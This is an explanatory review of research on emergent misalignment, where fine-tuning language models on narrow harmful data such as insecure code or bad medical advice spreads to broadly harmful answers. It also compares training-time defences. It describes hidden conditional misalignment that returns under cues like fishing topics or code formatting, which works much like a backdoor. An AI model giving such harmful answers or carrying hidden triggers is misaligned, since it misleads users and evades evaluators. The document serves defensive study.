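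Training on bad advice often causes more misalignment than training on bad code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several such datasets. The share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.1% to 4% after training on insecure code, to 20% after bad medical advice and to 25% after bad legal advice.

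In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping medical fine-tuning early kept it from spreading to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. But Kaczér and colleagues cite work that produced emergent misalignment in models with only half a billion weights, so data and training method probably matter as much as size.

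The broader category can also be harmless. Betley and co-authors reported that training a model on outdated names for birds makes it answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The old names fit both "use old names for birds" and "write like someone from that century". *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests for the same behaviour with 81 prompts, such as "What year is it right now?", and looks for answers that treat telegraphs or horse-drawn carriages as current technology.

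### Why the broad rule can be easier to learn

Soligo and co-authors (2026) compared a general solution, in which the model behaves badly everywhere, with a narrow one, in which it behaves badly only on the subject of the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that the general solution reaches a lower loss and has more influence on text similar to the pretraining data.

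A model with two weights shows how a bias of this kind could work. Let the harmfulness of an answer be

3a + bm

where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The weight a controls a general tendency to behave badly, and b controls a specifically medical one. The factor 3 represents a general tendency that pretraining has made easy to strengthen.

Every fine-tuning example has m = 1 and a target of 1, so any weights with 3a + b = 1 fit the data. If both weights start at zero, training changes a three times as fast as b and ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Harmfulness on other subjects is then 0.9. The narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 1, fits equally well but requires a change about 3.2 times as large, measured by √(a² + b²).

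To obtain the narrow solution in real models, Soligo and co-authors added a KL divergence penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on a separate set of examples, which discouraged changes in behaviour elsewhere. This suppressed the broad misalignment, but after they removed the penalty, a small amount of further training made the bad behaviour spread again.

In the two-weight model, the penalty holds a at zero but doesn't change the factor 3. If the penalty ends when b has reached 0.9, an error of 0.1 remains. Training then corrects most of this error through a, which raises harmfulness on other subjects to 0.09. A language model's loss practically never reaches zero, so some error nearly always remains. A real model may also move much further toward the general solution than this one does, because that solution has a lower loss.

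The narrow solution therefore fails the persistence test, even though its behaviour on new inputs looks right while the penalty applies. The penalty changes which solution training reaches, but it doesn't remove the pretrained preference for the general solution, which takes effect again once the penalty is gone.

### Where the bad behaviour spreads

If a model's existing categories determine how far the behaviour spreads, its representations before fine-tuning should predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They ran 822 user questions through each original model and measured the cosine distance between each question's middle-layer representation and the average for the training questions. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful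 its answers were.

Questions closer to the training data received more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. These figures overstate how well distance predicts any single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at similar distances and reported the best layer for each model. Open-ended questions also tended to be closer to the bad-advice datasets, and they leave more room for a harmful answer. But open-endedness doesn't explain the insecure-code results, where it wasn't strongly related to distance.

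*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the pretrained model's representations, before any post-training, could also predict alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. So at least some of the relevant structure forms during pretraining.

After narrow fine-tuning, how far misalignment spreads seems to depend more on the task than on the subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on bad answers from each dataset and tested it on all 12. Misalignment was usually highest on the task used in training and varied much less with the subject, so a model trained to tutor badly in one subject tended to tutor badly in the others too. Training on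 advice also strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

Some tasks leave less room for harm than others. It is hard, for example, to summarise a passage of mathematics harmfully without becoming incoherent. Askin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with artificial data, in which each task had two equally coherent answers, and arbitrarily labelled one misaligned. They trained a small network from scratch on both answers, aligned it to the other one, then fine-tuned it on the misaligned answer for one combination of subject and task. The change again spread more to similar tasks than to similar subjects.

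The artificial data also let the researchers control pretraining. The new answer spread more widely from tasks the network had learned well, perhaps because the network used the same computation for those tasks in every subject. Raising the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread to other subjects from 7% to 15% for the hardest task, while the spread for the easiest task stayed between 15% and 18%.

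The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tested. A developer who predicted the spread from subject alone could therefore miss much of it.

### A persona or a shortcut

Researchers have not yet settled on why narrow data have such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing kinds of explanation. In the first, fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a pattern of behaviour resembling a bad character that the model could already imitate. The second focuses on the intent that the data imply, and the third on the training process itself.

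Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so the difference between the two sets of representations came from the description. He used these differences to find the four main directions of change in each of four domains, including code. The directions overlapped far more across domains than random ones would (0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008).

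Adding these directions to the original model's representations, without any fine-tuning, caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned. Random additions had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model already contained some structure that could produce broad misalignment. But Nadaf started from a post-trained assistant, so the result doesn't show whether that structure came from pretraining.

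Li and colleagues argue against a single persona. They found that training on medical advice changed models in a similar direction to training on financial advice, but not to training on insecure code. In one model, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. These results conflict with Nadaf's less than they appear to, because he compared descriptions of a speaker in one unchanged model, while Li and colleagues compared models after different kinds of fine-tuning.

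They also found that instructing a model to be evil didn't produce the usual relation between distance and harmfulness. The correlation averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the −0.08 is an average over only four models, with results ranging from −0.66 to +0.69, so it is weak evidence against personas.

*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, proposes a simpler cause. Chat software wraps every question in the same template, which often begins with a fixed instruction to the assistant. The text before the question, called the prefix, is identical in the fine-tuning examples and in ordinary use. The data therefore also fit the rule "give bad advice whenever this prefix appears".

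To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad financial advice and replaced ten tokens of each prompt with similar ones. Replacing tokens in the prefix raised Qwen2.5-7B's average alignment score on general questions from 39.7 to 73.2, while replacing tokens in the question lowered it slightly, to 36.7.

They then left the prompt unchanged but restored the original model's attention values for the prefix, which the model uses to process later tokens. This raised the alignment score to 86.5 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 40.8 to 90.4 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama it also undid much of the bad financial advice, raising the score on financial questions from 22.8 to 70.0, so the prefix had become a cue for the narrow behaviour as well as the broad one.

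The effect also occurs when the trained behavior is harmless. After Zhao and colleagues trained Llama to answer factual questions with a single name or term, its answers to general questions shrank to an average of 17 words. Restoring the prefix brought that average back to 253 words, while answers to factual questions stayed at about two words. An evil persona would be hard to use as an explanation for this result.

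The location of the shortcut varies, though. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the template text after the question helped, but restoring the prefix didn't. When the researchers removed the whole prefix during training, emergent misalignment could still occur, and the shortcut seemed to shift to the text after the question. The shared template may trigger the behaviour, while a persona or some other pretrained structure may determine what the behaviour is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the template might activate a persona.

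### Blocking a concept during training

If a model has a representation of "behaving badly", a developer can try to prevent fine-tuning from using it. Casademunt and co-authors proposed a method for this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. The developer finds directions that represent an unwanted concept, removes them from the model's representations during training, and stops removing them when testing the model.

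The removal is a projection:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here h is a representation, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept. If the concept has only one direction, (0.6, 0.8), and h is (2, 1), then the part of h along that direction is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the concept.

In the two-weight model, this would remove the term 3a during training. Changing a would then not reduce the error, so training would have to change b. When the term was restored afterwards, a would still be zero. The method needs no counter-evidence from other subjects, but it requires directions that cover the broad concept and not the narrow behaviour.

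Nadaf fine-tuned a model on bad advice while projecting out persona directions he had found beforehand. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% without projection to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But projecting out the persona directions also kept the model from learning the narrow lesson, reducing how often it gave the bad advice it was meant to learn from 90% of the time to none. Nadaf points out that being a reckless adviser in one field may itself be part of the persona.

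Applying the projection only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, removed about 36% of the misalignment. Editing the finished weights was even less successful. Nadaf tried to erase the persona directions from a model's weights, then added a small amount of the persona back to its representations. The edited model became misaligned at the same dose as the unedited one. All of these results come from one model, so they don't rule out a more effective edit in another model.

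Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, preserved much more of the narrow behaviour by blocking a smaller set of features. To find these features, they compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a long list of features, most of them inactive. From the features that had changed, they selected those that could cause misalignment in the original model when strengthened and repair the misaligned model when reversed.

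For each feature that had grown stronger, they added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model during training, z₀ is its activation in the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If z₀ is 0.5, an activation of 0.8 adds 0.09λ to the loss, while one of 0.3 adds nothing. Features that had grown weaker have the reverse penalty.

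Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, this penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and the intended narrow behaviour by only 4%. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common. But with prolonged training, broad misalignment could return, apparently through features or layers that the penalty didn't cover, so the pretrained model seems able to learn the general solution in more than one way.

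### Comparing the defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. A good defence has to stop the broad behaviour without stopping the narrow lesson. (The lessons here are harmful, which makes this a demanding test, but a company would want the same of harmless ones.)

- A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues calculated it on the fine-tuning examples themselves, whereas Soligo and co-authors used other examples.
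- Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the representations during training, so the weights have less need to change in that direction. The developer removes the addition afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting does something similar in words. It tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant and omits this instruction later.
- Interleaving mixes ordinary good answers into the harmful data. In the improved version, the researchers chose answers that an aligned model found likely and misaligned models found unlikely, then excluded refusals.

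| Misaligned answers by Qwen2.5-7B | Medical training: general questions | Medical training: medical questions | Legal training: general questions | Legal training: legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Persona steering | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
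| Random good answers | 4.4% | 52.0% | 2.3% | 21.2% |
| Selected good answers | 1.5% | 52.4% | 0.8% | 21.7% |

Adding good answers, chosen for how strongly they contradict "behave badly", did best overall, although they added only 5% more data. A penalty on changes to the representations as a whole had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

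The KL penalty severely hindered learning when new meanings had to override old ones. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on arithmetic problems in which symbols such as "+" and "×" had swapped roles. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, but with the KL penalty the model scored 1% or less. The penalty slightly improved accuracy on questions in Faroese.

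Persona steering failed when the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model mathematics. Without steering, the model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With the evil direction added, it stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the strength of the steering. Whether the direction is added or subtracted also matters. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering away from the persona during training raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because the weights changed to compensate.

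Zhao and colleagues got weaker results from interleaving than Kaczér and colleagues did. Their own defence, TReFT, penalises changes to the internal attention values of the prefix, so that training has to rely more on the question. For Llama 3.1 8B with legal training, the average alignment scores were:

| Defence | General questions (higher is better) | Legal questions (lower means it learned the lesson) |
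|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Good answers from other subjects | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| KL penalty on other examples | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| TReFT on the prefix | 85.6 | 27.7 |

TReFT protected general behaviour best but also weakened the narrow lesson most. The two comparisons can't be combined into one ranking because they used different models, good answers and measures. An average score can stay low even when few answers fall below 30. Zhao and colleagues found that interleaving worked less well when the good answers came from data far from the fine-tuning subject.

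Another variation is to interleave examples in which the model describes itself. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that these self-reports worked better than ordinary good examples or inoculation prompting for GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences.

### Defences that hide the problem

A model can pass the usual tests and still have learned a broader category than its developer intended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make quick money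 in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

Here the good examples taught the model which subjects to behave badly on, without limiting the bad behaviour to recipes. They contradicted the rule "behave badly everywhere", but fitted "behave badly when the subject is fish or the sea" and "poison fish recipes" equally well.

The researchers found the same problem with insecure code. When they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary good conversations, it gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the training examples. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned.

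Training on good conversations after the insecure code didn't fully remove the effect either. Models could still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues after 10,000 good examples. This casts doubt on Askin and colleagues' finding that good examples from almost any one subject and task brought broad misalignment close to zero. They measured misalignment on general prompts, which may not have contained the cues that would bring it back.

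After inoculation prompting, the instruction used in training could still bring back the bad behaviour, and so could innocent instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model had generated its own training examples or when the examples included written reasoning, but neither change eliminated it.
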